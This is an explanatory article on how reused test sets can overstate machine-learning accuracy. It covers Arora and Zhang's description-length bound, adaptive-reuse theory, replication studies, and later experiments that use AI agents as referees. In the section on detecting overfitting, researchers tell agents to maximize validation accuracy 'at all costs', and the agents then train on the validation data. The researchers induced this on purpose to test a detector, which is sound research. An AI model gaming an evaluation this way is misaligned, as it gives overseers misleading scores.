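# Rip van Winkle's Razor and Sanjeev Arora's work on estimating overfit to test data

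## Why a reused test set can mislead

Machine learning researchers usually judge a classifier, a program that assigns a label to each input, by its score on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. The best-known test sets are public, and thousands of teams have scored models on the same examples for years. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), Princeton theoretical computer scientist Sanjeev Arora and his then colleague Yi Zhang examined how far such a score can differ from a model's real performance after so much reuse.

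In the textbook procedure, a team fits a model on a training set, uses a validation set to choose settings such as the size of the network, and measures the finished model on a test set. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that drove much of the progress in computer vision, has 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. But most papers used the validation images both to develop and to score their models, so Arora and Zhang treat those as the test set.

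A model's population error is its expected error rate on fresh examples from the distribution that produced the test set. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers use the test error, the fraction of test examples the model gets wrong, as a stand-in. The meta-overfitting error is the gap between them:

$$\text{meta-overfitting error} = L_D(f) - L_S(f)$$

Here $L_D(f)$ is the population error of the classifier $f$ and $L_S(f)$ is its error on the test set $S$. A positive value means that the model does worse on the population than on the test set. This differs from the generalization gap, which is the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and on unseen data. Large networks can fit their training images almost perfectly, so researchers expect a generalization gap and use a test set to avoid relying on training accuracy. Meta-overfitting is the same problem with the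 test set in place of the training set, and it can arise when researchers reuse the test set to choose between models.

### How fast the error can grow

If a team chooses a model without consulting the test set, the model's test error is an average over N independent examples, and it typically differs from the model's true error by about $1/\sqrt{N}$ due to chance.

Suppose the team fixes t models in advance and scores them all on the same N test examples. Some will score well by luck. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any given score differs from the model's true performance by more than ε is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 N}$, so the chance that at least one of the t scores does is at most t times that. Solving for ε gives a largest error of about $\sqrt{\log t / N}$. Because this error depends on t only through its logarithm, a test set of decent size can be used to score an enormous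 number of models accurately.

The argument fails under adaptive reuse, where researchers choose the next model based on earlier models' scores, because later models then depend on the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) made this problem the subject of a new field in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) noted that each score can take N + 1 values and that each value could lead the researcher to a different next model. After t rounds, the researcher could have reached any of $(N+1)^{t-1}$ models. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to t, so the possible error rises to $\sqrt{t/N}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) point out in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* that a researcher would do equally well by splitting the test set into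 t pieces and using one for each model.

How large is t? In the slides of a February talk, Arora (2021), in *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning*, gave an estimate of 10 million to 100 million models tested on ImageNet. With N = 50,000, and ignoring constant factors, the three rates come to this:

| How the team chose its models | Rate | 10 million models | 100 million models |
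|---|---|---|---|
| One model, without the test set | $1/\sqrt{N}$ | 0.4% (one model) | 0.4% (one model) |
| t models, fixed in advance | $\sqrt{\log t / N}$ | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| t models, chosen adaptively | up to $\sqrt{t/N}$ | 1,400% | 4,500% |

No error rate can exceed 100%, so the last row is a vacuous bound, an upper limit too large to tell us anything. (Under the cutting scheme, each of 10 million models would get one two-hundredth of an image.)

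*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to reach the worst case using only coin flips. Suppose someone submits 1,000 classifiers that guess at random on a test set of 10,000 examples with two possible labels. Their scores scatter around 50%, typically by half a point. The person discards the classifiers that scored below 50%, leaving about 500 with an average score of about 50.4%, and then submits their majority vote on each example. Each remaining classifier is right slightly more than half the time on this particular test set, and combining 500 of them amplifies that advantage. The majority vote scores about 57%, some fourteen standard errors above chance. On new examples it scores 50%, because each classifier is still guessing at random.

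The undeserved advantage in this recipe grows as $\sqrt{t/N}$, the same as the worst-case rate. Only the final classifier depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to reach that rate. Mania and colleagues note that this step resembles the common practice of combining a selection of models into an ensemble.

### Protocols that protect a test set

Whoever holds the test set can limit overfitting by controlling how much information about it they release. Dwork and colleagues did this using differential privacy, a tool from privacy research. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one example barely alters the probability of any output. The simplest way to achieve this is to add random noise to every score before releasing it. Researchers can then use the noisy scores however they like, because anything they build from private outputs is also private. Dwork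 and colleagues proved that a model chosen this way will, with high probability, have a test error close to its population error.

Later refinements reduced the worst-case error for noisy scores to roughly $t^{1/4}/\sqrt{N}$. The number of permitted uses therefore grows as the square of the test set's size, as Hardt (2015) explains for a general audience in *The reusable holdout*. This is a big improvement, but at Arora's counts for ImageNet it would still allow an error of 25% to 45%.

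The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, gives less feedback and gets a better guarantee. It announces a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of η leaves room for only about 1/η improvements. A short list of when these improvements came and how large they were is enough to reconstruct all the feedback anyone received. Few such lists are possible, which limits the number of models that the feedback could have led to. After k submissions, the error of the leading score is at most about $(\log k/N)^{1/3}$, or 7% at ImageNet's size and Arora's counts. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from one contest through the Ladder, the ranking hardly changed.

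These protocols are no reason to trust an ordinary ImageNet score, because the labels are public and any team can compute its exact accuracy as often as it likes. Blum and Hardt note that a researcher who uses the test set only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the Ladder. But Arora writes in his slides that real experimenters do not follow these protocols, and that nobody could verify it if they did.

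### What fresh test data revealed

Dwork and colleagues thought public competitions already showed that reusing a test set can lead to overfitting, since scores on the reused set were often higher than scores on a fresh one. Larger studies since then have mostly found little evidence of such overfitting.

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested a broad range of deep networks on a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. The new set contained about 2,000 unused images from the original source, labelled by the original rules, and the networks' accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower on it. A larger follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), added 10,000 new images for ImageNet. It found drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where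 the loss was equal to about five years of progress.

Comparing the models suggests that test-set reuse did not cause these drops in accuracy, although the theory allows it to cause drops this large. If reuse were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, since they inherit the most tuning on the old test set, but they tended to lose less. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early convolutional network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the rankings barely changed. Even Fisher vectors, a technique from before the deep-network era, lost 11 points on ImageNet.

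Recht and colleagues therefore blame a small shift in the data. Sampling error accounts for only about one point either way, and the choice of images matters far more. They showed this by assembling three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed in how often crowd workers had agreed that a picture showed its label. Models lost an average of 11.8 points on the set meant to match the original and 3.2 on a set with a stricter cut-off, but gained 2.1 on the pictures with the highest agreement.

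Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy on the "matched" set to noise in the matching. Each picture had only about ten judgments. The pool of candidates held more doubtful pictures than ImageNet did, so a candidate with 75% agreement was more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same score to have reached it by luck. With 40 fresh judgments per picture, agreement averaged 80.7% on the new set and 85.2% on the old. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to the fact that more of the new images have several valid labels, of which the scoring accepts only one.

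Both accounts suggest that reuse is not the cause, but they do not rule it out entirely. Recht and colleagues concede that adaptive reuse might account for the same few points of lost accuracy in every model, which would leave rankings and slopes unchanged. On ImageNet, that loss could presumably be no larger than the part of the drop that nobody has explained.

Models can also overfit to the way a dataset was labelled, which the meta-overfitting error does not measure. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the validation images more carefully and found that recent models' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels. They ask whether the field has begun to fit the quirks of the original labelling procedure. Fresh examples labelled the same way would have the same quirks, so neither population error nor test error would reveal this overfitting.

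The cleanest evidence on test-set reuse comes from Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests. Kaggle usually splits each hidden test set at random, shows contestants their scores on the public part, and decides the final ranking on the private part, so a shift between old and new data seldom affects the comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 of these contests. In 33 of the 34 that used plain accuracy, public and private scores tracked each other closely. The organisers of the remaining contest confirmed a problem with its split.

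One speech-recognition contest drew 24,263 submissions against a public set of 3,171 examples, far past the point where the adaptive bound becomes vacuous. Among the top tenth of those submissions, private scores were, if anything, slightly higher than public ones. In another large contest, the top submissions' public scores were inflated by about one point. Statistical tests also found more small gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred. The large gaps came from contests with faulty splits or tiny test sets, one of which had 90 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum. Still, their busiest contest had 35,247 submissions, hundreds of times fewer than Arora's lowest figure for ImageNet.

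### Rival explanations

Several explanations for the missing overfitting are on offer, and they may all be partly right.

Mania and colleagues argue that similarity between models gives a researcher fewer separate chances to get lucky on a reused test set. On average, any two of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors were independent. Arora and Zhang object that the calculation behind this argument assumes models make independent mistakes on hard examples, though only its most generous version does.

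Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) argue in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that a reused test set is harder to overfit when it has many classes, because wrong guesses are harder to exploit when there are many possible labels. Their best deliberate attack on ImageNet inflated accuracy by about 3 points after 5,000 tests, while the $\sqrt{t/N}$ bound, for $t$ tests on $N$ examples, would allow 32.

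Zrnic and Hardt assume that researchers gradually forget older results, and prove that steady forgetting restores the mild $\sqrt{\log t/N}$ rate. Arora and Zhang find this assumption interesting, but think it can't be tested and doesn't help anyone detect meta-overfitting when it happens.

A researcher with one model and a high score therefore can't easily tell how far the model has overfit the test set. The guarantee that covers every way of working is vacuous, and the reassuring evidence comes from other people's contests or from new test sets that took great labour to build and turned out to differ from the old ones. In finance or astronomy, where some events happen only once, nobody can collect a second test set. Arora and Zhang wanted a limit on overfitting that anyone could calculate for a given model, however many others had come before it. They tried to derive it from the model's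 description length, the fewest bits that let a suitable reader reproduce the result.

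## How the razor turns a description into an error bound

Arora and Zhang started from a result they call folklore. If k bits are enough to describe a model, then with high probability over the choice of a test set of N examples, the model's meta-overfitting error is at most $\sqrt{k/N}$, up to a small constant factor.

The proof requires that the language of the descriptions and the reader who turns each one into a model be fixed before anyone draws the test set. There are only $2^k$ strings of k bits, so this reader can produce at most $2^k$ models from them. None of these models depends on the test set, so the argument for t models fixed in advance applies with $2^k$ in place of t, and its error of about $\sqrt{\log t/N}$ becomes about $\sqrt{k/N}$. The key step, adding up the risks of all the models, is a union bound.

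The razor replaces t, the number of models tested in the earlier argument, with $2^k$, the number of models that k bits can describe. A researcher who adapts to earlier scores still ends up with one of these models, so the number tested before it doesn't matter. For a description of 426 bits there are about $10^{128}$ possible models, but the error bound depends on that number only through its logarithm.

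In the coin-flipping recipe, a reader could regenerate all 1,000 random classifiers from a short instruction, but not work out which ones to keep for the vote, because that depends on the test labels. The description needs one more bit per classifier to supply this information about the test set. With 1,000 extra bits and 10,000 test examples, the union bound allows an error of about 19 points, well above the recipe's 7-point gain.

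Finding a k small enough to be useful is difficult. In his slides, Arora considers ResNet-34, an image classifier with about 20 million parameters. Even at one bit per parameter, $\sqrt{k/N}$ on ImageNet is 2,000%. The code that trains the network is much shorter, but it uses large software libraries. Arora argues that k must include the libraries, because people wrote them after the test set came out and may have been guided by what worked on ImageNet.

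### A referee who slept through the research

Arora and Zhang based their shorter description on how scientists check each other's work. A paper has to explain its training method well enough for a referee to reproduce the result using the public training set, but it does not have to list the parameters. Training starts from random numbers, so a referee who follows the method will get very different parameters from the original team's but similar accuracy. Arora and Zhang count a method as reproducible only if it works for most random starts, say at least half.

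The length of the recipe depends on what the referee already knows. Someone who knows no calculus would need a very long explanation, while an up-to-date expert would need almost none. Arora and Zhang therefore specify a referee who is informed, meaning that they know everything humanity knew when the test set was created, and unbiased, meaning that they know nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the smallest number of bits that lets this referee reproduce the claimed result. The method is named after Occam's razor and Rip van Winkle, the man in Washington Irving's story who sleeps for twenty years.

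The referee's knowledge keeps descriptions short, but the proof's union bound requires the referee to be independent of the test set. A referee who knows nothing from after the test set was created meets this condition. Arora and Zhang note that the test set could even be drawn after the referee receives the description.

Rip van Winkle's Razor gives the example of two common training techniques. Momentum, which carries over part of each update into the next, was well studied before ImageNet's test set existed, so the referee understands "Train with momentum 0.9". Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch of examples, came later and might have become popular because it raised scores on well-known test sets. "Use Batch Normalization" would therefore pass on information about the test set while adding almost nothing to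 the description's length, so the description has to spell out the formula instead.

The description may leave out hardware details, on the assumption that they affect only the speed of training. It may also refer to a technique by the ISBN and page number of a book the referee knows. It may not use shortcuts that rely on recent work. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) observe in *The Benchmark Lottery* that researchers often take one such shortcut, starting from the released weights of an earlier successful model. Under the razor's rules, a description of the new model would also have to explain how to produce those weights.

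Dwork, Feldman and colleagues had used description length to study test-set reuse six years earlier, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They considered an analyst who works in steps, each guided by what earlier steps revealed about the data. If k bits can record everything the earlier steps revealed, the next step has at most $2^k$ possible starting points. If the analyst would be misled from each one with probability β, the overall risk is at most $2^k\beta$. Dwork and colleagues used this bound to design a protocol that answers yes-or-no questions about a test set. If most of the answers are as expected, they can all be reconstructed from a short record. They note that Blum and Hardt's analysis of the Ladder uses the same technique.

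Arora and Zhang do not cite that paper, though they remark that the Ladder's proof uses an idea that seems close to theirs. They contributed a way to apply the argument afterwards. The 2015 guarantee requires a record of everything the analyst learned from the test set, which nobody has for ImageNet, but the razor needs only the finished model and a description of how to train it.

### The theorem and a worked example

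The full theorem improves on the folklore version by taking account of how often the model errs. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of test set, every model f that the referee can rebuild has a population error of at most $p^*$, where

$$p^* = L_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\;\, p^*(1-p^*)\,\bigl(|f|_r + \log_2(C/\delta)\bigr)}{N}}$$

Here $L_S(f)$ is the test error, $|f|_r$ is the description length for the referee r, and C is the longest description allowed. The bound includes $\log_2(C/\delta)$ because nobody fixes the length in advance, so the proof treats each length from 1 to C separately and gives each an equal share of the risk δ. The guarantee holds for all describable models at once, so a single 5% risk covers every paper that uses the same test set and referee.

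The factor $p^*(1-p^*)$ appears because the score of a model that rarely errs varies less by chance than the score of one that errs half the time. The bound on the population error therefore depends on the population error itself, which is unknown. Arora and Zhang start with a crude guess for the error, put it into the right-hand side, and feed the result back in until it stops changing, at a value called a fixed point.

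Take ResNet-152, a 152-layer relative of ResNet-34. Its test error is 4.49%, counting an answer as wrong only if the true class is missing from the model's five best guesses. Arora and Zhang's shortest description of it has 426 bits, and they set C = 5,000, δ = 0.05 and N = 50,000. Then $\log_2(C/\delta)$ is about 16.6, which brings the total to 442.6 bits, and the formula becomes

$$p^* = 0.0449 + \sqrt{0.0123\; p^*(1-p^*)}$$

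An initial guess of 50% gives 10.0%. Putting each result back in gives 7.8%, 7.5% and 7.4%, and the sequence settles at 7.39%. So, with 95% confidence, test-set reuse and chance together have made the model look at most 2.9 percentage points better than it is.

A plain Hoeffding bound with the same number of bits would allow a gap of 5.5 points. This bound is the first step of the calculation above, which starts from a guess of 50%, where chance variation is largest. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, explain that Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible errors and ignores their variance. It is therefore sharp for a model that errs half the time and loose for an accurate one. For ResNet-152, accounting for the variance nearly halves the gap.

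### Counting the bits

Arora and Zhang's descriptions mix English, equations and network diagrams, and each needs its own counting rule.

Arora and Zhang measure the length of an English description in two ways. One is to count 1 bit per character, based on estimates of how predictable written English is. Claude Shannon estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character in 1951, and a modern language model reaches 0.99 on Wikipedia text. The other is to count 10 bits per word, which is enough to pick any word from a dictionary of 875. That is the size of the general vocabulary in Simplified Technical English, a restricted language for aircraft maintenance manuals. Arora and Zhang reason that this vocabulary should be enough because training a network should be no harder to explain than flying a jetliner.

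For an equation, they draw a graph that links its quantities and operations, and count the bits needed to write the graph down. Their example is batch normalization:

$$BN(x) = b + g\cdot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+0.01}}$$

They count seven quantities and five operations, so a 4-bit number can label each of the twelve. Twelve links at 5 bits each take 60 bits: 4 for the label and 1 for the order of the arguments. The constant 0.01 takes 8 bits, and each operation takes 5 because the referee knows 25 of them. The total is 93 bits, which they round to 100. (The formula seems to contain six operations, but the extra one would add only 5 bits.)

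Network architectures are described the same way. The referee knows ten basic types of layer, so naming one takes 4 bits, plus a few more for settings such as filter size. A ResNet consists mostly of copies of one small block, whose input skips ahead and is added to its output. The description defines the block once and then gives the number of repeats. For ResNet-152, the whole chain from image to label takes 86 bits on top of the definition of the block. Depth therefore adds little to the length of the description, since 36 copies of a block take hardly more bits than three.

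The biggest choice in the count is whether to assume that the referee already knows AlexNet, the network whose wide margin of victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest set off the deep learning boom. Later networks inherited its methods for varying the training images and for testing, so the descriptions can skip those methods if the referee knows AlexNet. Arora and Zhang point out that the AlexNet paper was due before the 2012 contest began, and that its developers built the network using the 2010 data. They leave the question open and give both counts. Their other network, DenseNet-264, passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block.

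| Model (test error) | Charge for English | Bits if referee knows AlexNet | Bound on population error | Bits if not | Bound on population error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (4.49%) | 1 per character | 426 | 7.39% | 729 | 8.49% |
| ResNet-152 (4.49%) | 10 per word | 556 | 7.89% | 1,032 | 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 (5.29%) | 1 per character | 362 | 8.08% | 741 | 9.55% |
| DenseNet-264 (5.29%) | 10 per word | 454 | 8.47% | 980 | 10.35% |

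Strictly, an unbiased referee may not know about AlexNet if it was finished after the test set was created. The theorem requires only that the referee's knowledge be independent of the test set, and AlexNet's methods may well meet that condition. But the published paper also reports results from the 2012 contest, so its text did change after the deadline. The columns without AlexNet are therefore safer to quote, though their bounds are 1.1 to 1.9 points looser.

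### Who chose the encoding, and when?

Statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, argues that proofs of this kind work because there are few short strings, so a model with a short description comes from a small set. Anyone who kept to elaborate rules of one particular style would get the same guarantee. In his view, the guarantee has nothing to do with simple models being better, though the name "razor" suggests it does.

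The encoding must therefore be fixed before the test set can influence it. Otherwise, someone could devise a code today that represents ResNet-152 by the single digit 1, and the resulting bound would be worthless. Bertran and colleagues' version of the theorem explicitly requires the length limit and the vocabulary to be fixed before anyone observes the validation data.

Arora and Zhang wrote their vocabulary about nine years after the test set appeared, when both networks were already famous. Their partial reply is that the compression method adds nothing to a description's length provided that every paper uses the same one, and that the vocabulary holds only ideas that predate the test set or did not depend on it. (They include AdaDelta, a training method published just after the 2012 contest, because its paper reported no ImageNet experiments. Neither description uses it.) A shared code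 stops authors from tailoring one to their own model, but whoever writes it can still favour the kinds of model that have already done well.

One can account for such favouritism by adding $\log_2 M$ bits to the description when the code is picked from $M$ candidates. If the literature of 2012 offered 100 types of layer, for example, choosing the ten in the vocabulary would take 44 bits, and the lowest ResNet-152 bound would rise from 7.39% to about 7.56%. The increase is small because the gap grows roughly with the square root of the description length. Even doubling that length would raise the bound to only 8.9%.

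Counting English at one bit per character is harder to defend. That rate is an estimated average, and Arora and Zhang did not compress their descriptions to that length. The figure of 0.99 for Wikipedia comes from Transformer-XL, a 2019 neural network that a referee asleep since 2012 would not have for decoding. Arora and Zhang expect technical prose to be more predictable than Wikipedia, but leave the measurement to future work. They also have not written their 875-word dictionary for deep learning, apart from a partial list.

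The bit count can vary a lot. In slides from the day of the paper's release, Arora described ResNet-34 in 190 words and put the length at about 2,500 bits. His description includes the image-variation and testing methods, so the fair comparison is with the 729 or 1,032 bits that the paper gives for the much deeper ResNet-152. At 2,500 bits, the theorem would raise the ResNet-152 bound to about 13.5%, which is 9 points above the test error. The slide gives a meta-overfitting error below 7%, which the theorem does not support at that length.

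Still, the bound remains meaningful even when the description is encoded inefficiently. A description of 1,000 characters stored as ordinary text, at 8 bits each, would put the bound for ResNet-152 at about 25%. That is weak but not vacuous, whereas the adaptive worst-case bound is thousands of percent. The claim that a useful bound exists therefore looks much safer than any particular figure in the table.

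### What the bound leaves open

ResNet-152 beats DenseNet-264 by 0.8 points on the test set. On a fresh test set of this size, chance would rarely move either score by more than 0.2 points, so a lead of 0.8 would be convincing. The razor cannot confirm this lead because the theorem gives only an upper bound on each model's true error, and the bound for ResNet-152 is well above DenseNet-264's test error of 5.29%. Lowering the bound to 5.29% would require describing ResNet-152 in about 29 bits, or three words at 10 bits each. Published improvements are often smaller than 0.8 points, so even when the razor can show that a new model is good, it often can't show that the model is better than the previous one.

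The limit also depends on the size of the test set. With 1,000 test examples instead of 50,000, the same 426 bits and test error would give a limit of about 43%. Arora suggests that the method could serve other sciences "with reasonable sized datasets", but some fields that cannot collect a second test set may have a first one that is too small for the razor to help.

The theorem compares performance on the test set with performance on fresh examples from the same distribution, so it does not cover the drops in accuracy that Recht and colleagues traced to a shift in the images.

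Finally, the bound applies to the network that the referee rebuilds, not the weights that the original team published. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their version. Suppose a team trained its network from 1,000 random starts and published the one with the best test score. A referee who followed the description would get a typical network, not the lucky one. In principle, the description could name the lucky start, which would take only about 10 more bits and raise the lowest ResNet-152 bound to 7.43%. Arora and Zhang's vocabulary includes a command for setting the random seed. But naming the start would work only if the description also fixed every other detail that affects the final weights, and their descriptions are far too brief for that.

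The rebuilt network must also match the published score, or the 4.49% in the calculation belongs to a different model. Arora and Zhang report no attempt to train either network from their descriptions. In descriptions this short, small slips can matter. Their main text sets the basic width of ResNet-152 at 32 channels, but the full description in their appendix sets it at 64. A referee who followed the main text would build a narrower network, whose score is unknown.

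## Tests of the idea and its limits for current benchmarks

Five years after Arora and Zhang's paper, Bertran and colleagues tested its idea experimentally, using AI agents in place of the imagined referee. These agents are language models that write and run code on their own. They suit the role because researchers can reset them, and a fresh copy has no memory of earlier runs except what the researchers put in its prompt.

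### An agent as referee

Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus model played three roles. The explorer edited training code, trained a model, received its score on a validation set and decided what to try next, for up to several hundred rounds. The compressor read the explorer's logs and wrote a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reproducer received that prompt and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code, and had to train a model that performed as well as the explorer's. The validation set stood in for the reused test set. A separate held-out set, which no agent could access, was used to measure each model's performance on unseen data.

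These prompts are about as long as the razor's descriptions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32 tokens are about 530 bits, while Arora and Zhang's descriptions were 362 to 1,032 bits long. For a 32-token prompt and a validation set of 25,000 examples, Bertran and colleagues' theorem would allow an error of about 9 points. They consider this bound loose because it counts as many bits for gibberish as for a sensible recipe with the same number of tokens, and they use token count only as a rough measure of description length.

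Every time the explorer beat its own best score, the experiment recorded a checkpoint, and the reproducer tried to reproduce it. The reproducer passed if its validation score was at most 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms.

| Dataset | Task | Validation examples | Checkpoints passed with 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-Expr | Classify synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Folktables | Predict income bracket from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
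| SST-2 | Judge the sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| HH-RLHF | Predict which chatbot answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Predict Wikipedia text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Remove noise from images, to train an image generator | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| ImageNet | Classify photographs | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify tiny pictures | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |

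In total, 38 of 41 passed, and doubling the prompts to 64 tokens did not change that. But the 5% margin is wide, at more than four points for a model with 94% accuracy. Bertran and colleagues also gave some reproducers a blank prompt, and these averaged 91.1% on SST-2 and 79.2% on Folktables. The best explorer models in a companion experiment reached 94.3% and 81.9%. A blank prompt would therefore probably have passed on both datasets, so the eight passes there are little evidence of what the prompts contributed.

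The language-model example is more convincing. On WikiText-103, the explorer arrived at a small GPT-style network with about 30 non-default choices. Bertran and colleagues compressed the recipe into prompts ranging from 64 tokens down to 4 and gave each prompt to five reproducers. Performance held up with prompts as short as 16 tokens, so the reproducers evidently needed little of the recipe spelled out. It fell sharply at 8 tokens, where the prompt was too short to include the batch size and two details of the architecture.

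In the companion experiment, a stricter version of the Ladder, the explorer learned only one bit per attempt: whether the new model had beaten its best so far. Bertran and colleagues set a limit of 50 attempts and seven improvements in advance. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 attempts in

$$\binom{49}{6} \approx 14 \text{ million}$$

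ways, which is about 24 bits of information. With 5,000 validation examples, Hoeffding's inequality then gives an error of at most 4.7 points. A version that takes account of the variance gave margins between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification datasets, and the actual differences between validation and held-out accuracy, 0.0 to 1.9 points, all fell within them. The explorer did at least as well with one bit as with full scores on all eight datasets.

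This guarantee covers the explorer's own model, whereas the razor covers only a rebuilt version of it. However, a team must adopt the protocol before it starts, so the protocol cannot help with benchmarks that people have already used freely.

### Can the test detect overfitting?

None of the explorers in the main experiment overfitted noticeably, so Bertran and colleagues tried to produce some that did. They let the explorers open the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs". On several tasks they also added wrong labels or shrank the validation set, which for CIFAR-10 went from 5,000 images to 200. The explorers then trained on the validation data.

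At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the held-out score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce thus detected overfitting with 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

The detector clearly works on blatant cheating. Benchmark users worry more about gains of a point or two from choosing models by their benchmark scores, and the experiment provides little evidence about those. A checkpoint inflated by 4% would count as honest under these definitions and could also pass the reproduction test. Bertran and colleagues say they did not try to model every subtle form of overuse.

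### Is the agent an unbiased referee?

The razor's referee must know nothing discovered after the test set appeared. Claude Opus does not meet that condition for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because its training text includes years of research on both. One CIFAR-10 prompt includes the phrase "VGG-style CNN with BatchNorm", which names a network design and a technique introduced several years after the dataset. Under the razor's rules, both terms would need an explanation. The rules would also exclude the SST-2 prompt, which starts from a pretrained language model.

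Bertran and colleagues assume in their theorem that information about the validation set reaches the final model only through the prompt or the one-bit answers. A language model that had memorized validation examples could violate this assumption. They give two reasons to doubt that this happened. The explorer improved over many rounds instead of starting with its best model, and reproducers did worse when the prompt became very short. They also made the agents train from scratch on ImageNet. They concede that the concern remains and suggest repeating the work on datasets collected after the language model's training ended.

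Their two reasons count against memorized answers, but not against general knowledge of what scores well on CIFAR-10. The blank-prompt test could have shown how much the reproducer knew beforehand, but its six datasets didn't include CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The held-out set doesn't help either, because for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the held-out and validation sets are random halves of the standard public evaluation set. If researchers have collectively overfitted to those images, they have overfitted to both halves. The experiment therefore measures how much one agent's search overfits, given everything the field already knows.

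Gene-Expr is the clearest test because it is synthetic, so no earlier researcher could have tuned a method to it. Reproducers with a blank prompt averaged 61.8%, the best one-bit explorer reached 74.9%, and the 32-token prompts passed at all four checkpoints. So a referee with no inside knowledge can reproduce a real improvement from a short description, at least on one artificial dataset.

### Tuning on the test set

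The textbook rule is that researchers should not use test scores to choose hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as its learning rate. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) show from widely used code for ImageNet and the GLUE language tasks that many do it anyway. To measure how much this inflates scores, they trained eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, with 30 runs per architecture and 30 random settings per run, for a total of 36,000 models. In each run they picked one setting by validation score and one by test score, then compared the two on the test set.

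The inflation was real but small, averaging between 0.08 and 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, depending on the architecture, while repeated runs of the same architecture varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs there was no inflation, nearly always because both methods had picked the same setting. On MRPC, a small GLUE task about recognizing paraphrases, only 13% of runs showed no inflation, and the average was 1.0 to 1.6 points, about as large as the noise between runs. The rankings stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one adjacent pair switched order on each of the other two.

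Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should disclose test-set tuning. Disclosure would help because the rankings are stable only if everyone tunes the same way. On MRPC, the language model DeBERTa beats RoBERTa when both follow the same rule, but RoBERTa tuned on the test set scores 87.1%, higher than a properly tuned DeBERTa at 86.2%.

The study also provides little evidence about adaptive reuse. Random search chooses settings without using earlier scores, so it falls under the mild case where error grows as $\sqrt{\log t/N}$. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods which learn from earlier scores could overfit more, and that one team's 30 trials are not equivalent to years of selection by a whole field.

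### Leaderboards with many criteria

Blum and Hardt reassured readers that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) show why this reassurance is weaker when a leaderboard has many criteria, as those for language models usually do.

Suppose three models are submitted in turn. The first has error rates of 10% and 90% on two tasks, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. The third model does not improve on the second's average error, so a Ladder based on the average would release nothing new. But the third model has the lowest error on the second task. A leaderboard that lets users weight the tasks as they like must reveal this, and each such release gives developers more information about the test set.

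Allouah and Duchi's theorem concerns how large a test set must be to report the best score accurately, under any weighting of the criteria, through k adaptive submissions. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size grows only as log k, as it would if the submissions were not adaptive. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log k, the required size grows as $\sqrt{k}$, the same rate as for answering k arbitrary adaptive questions about the data. In between, it grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For 10 million submissions, the natural logarithm of k is about 16, so a leaderboard with a few dozen tasks might already face the $\sqrt{k}$ requirement, though the theorem does not specify the constants. Releasing only the name of an approximately best model does not avoid this requirement.

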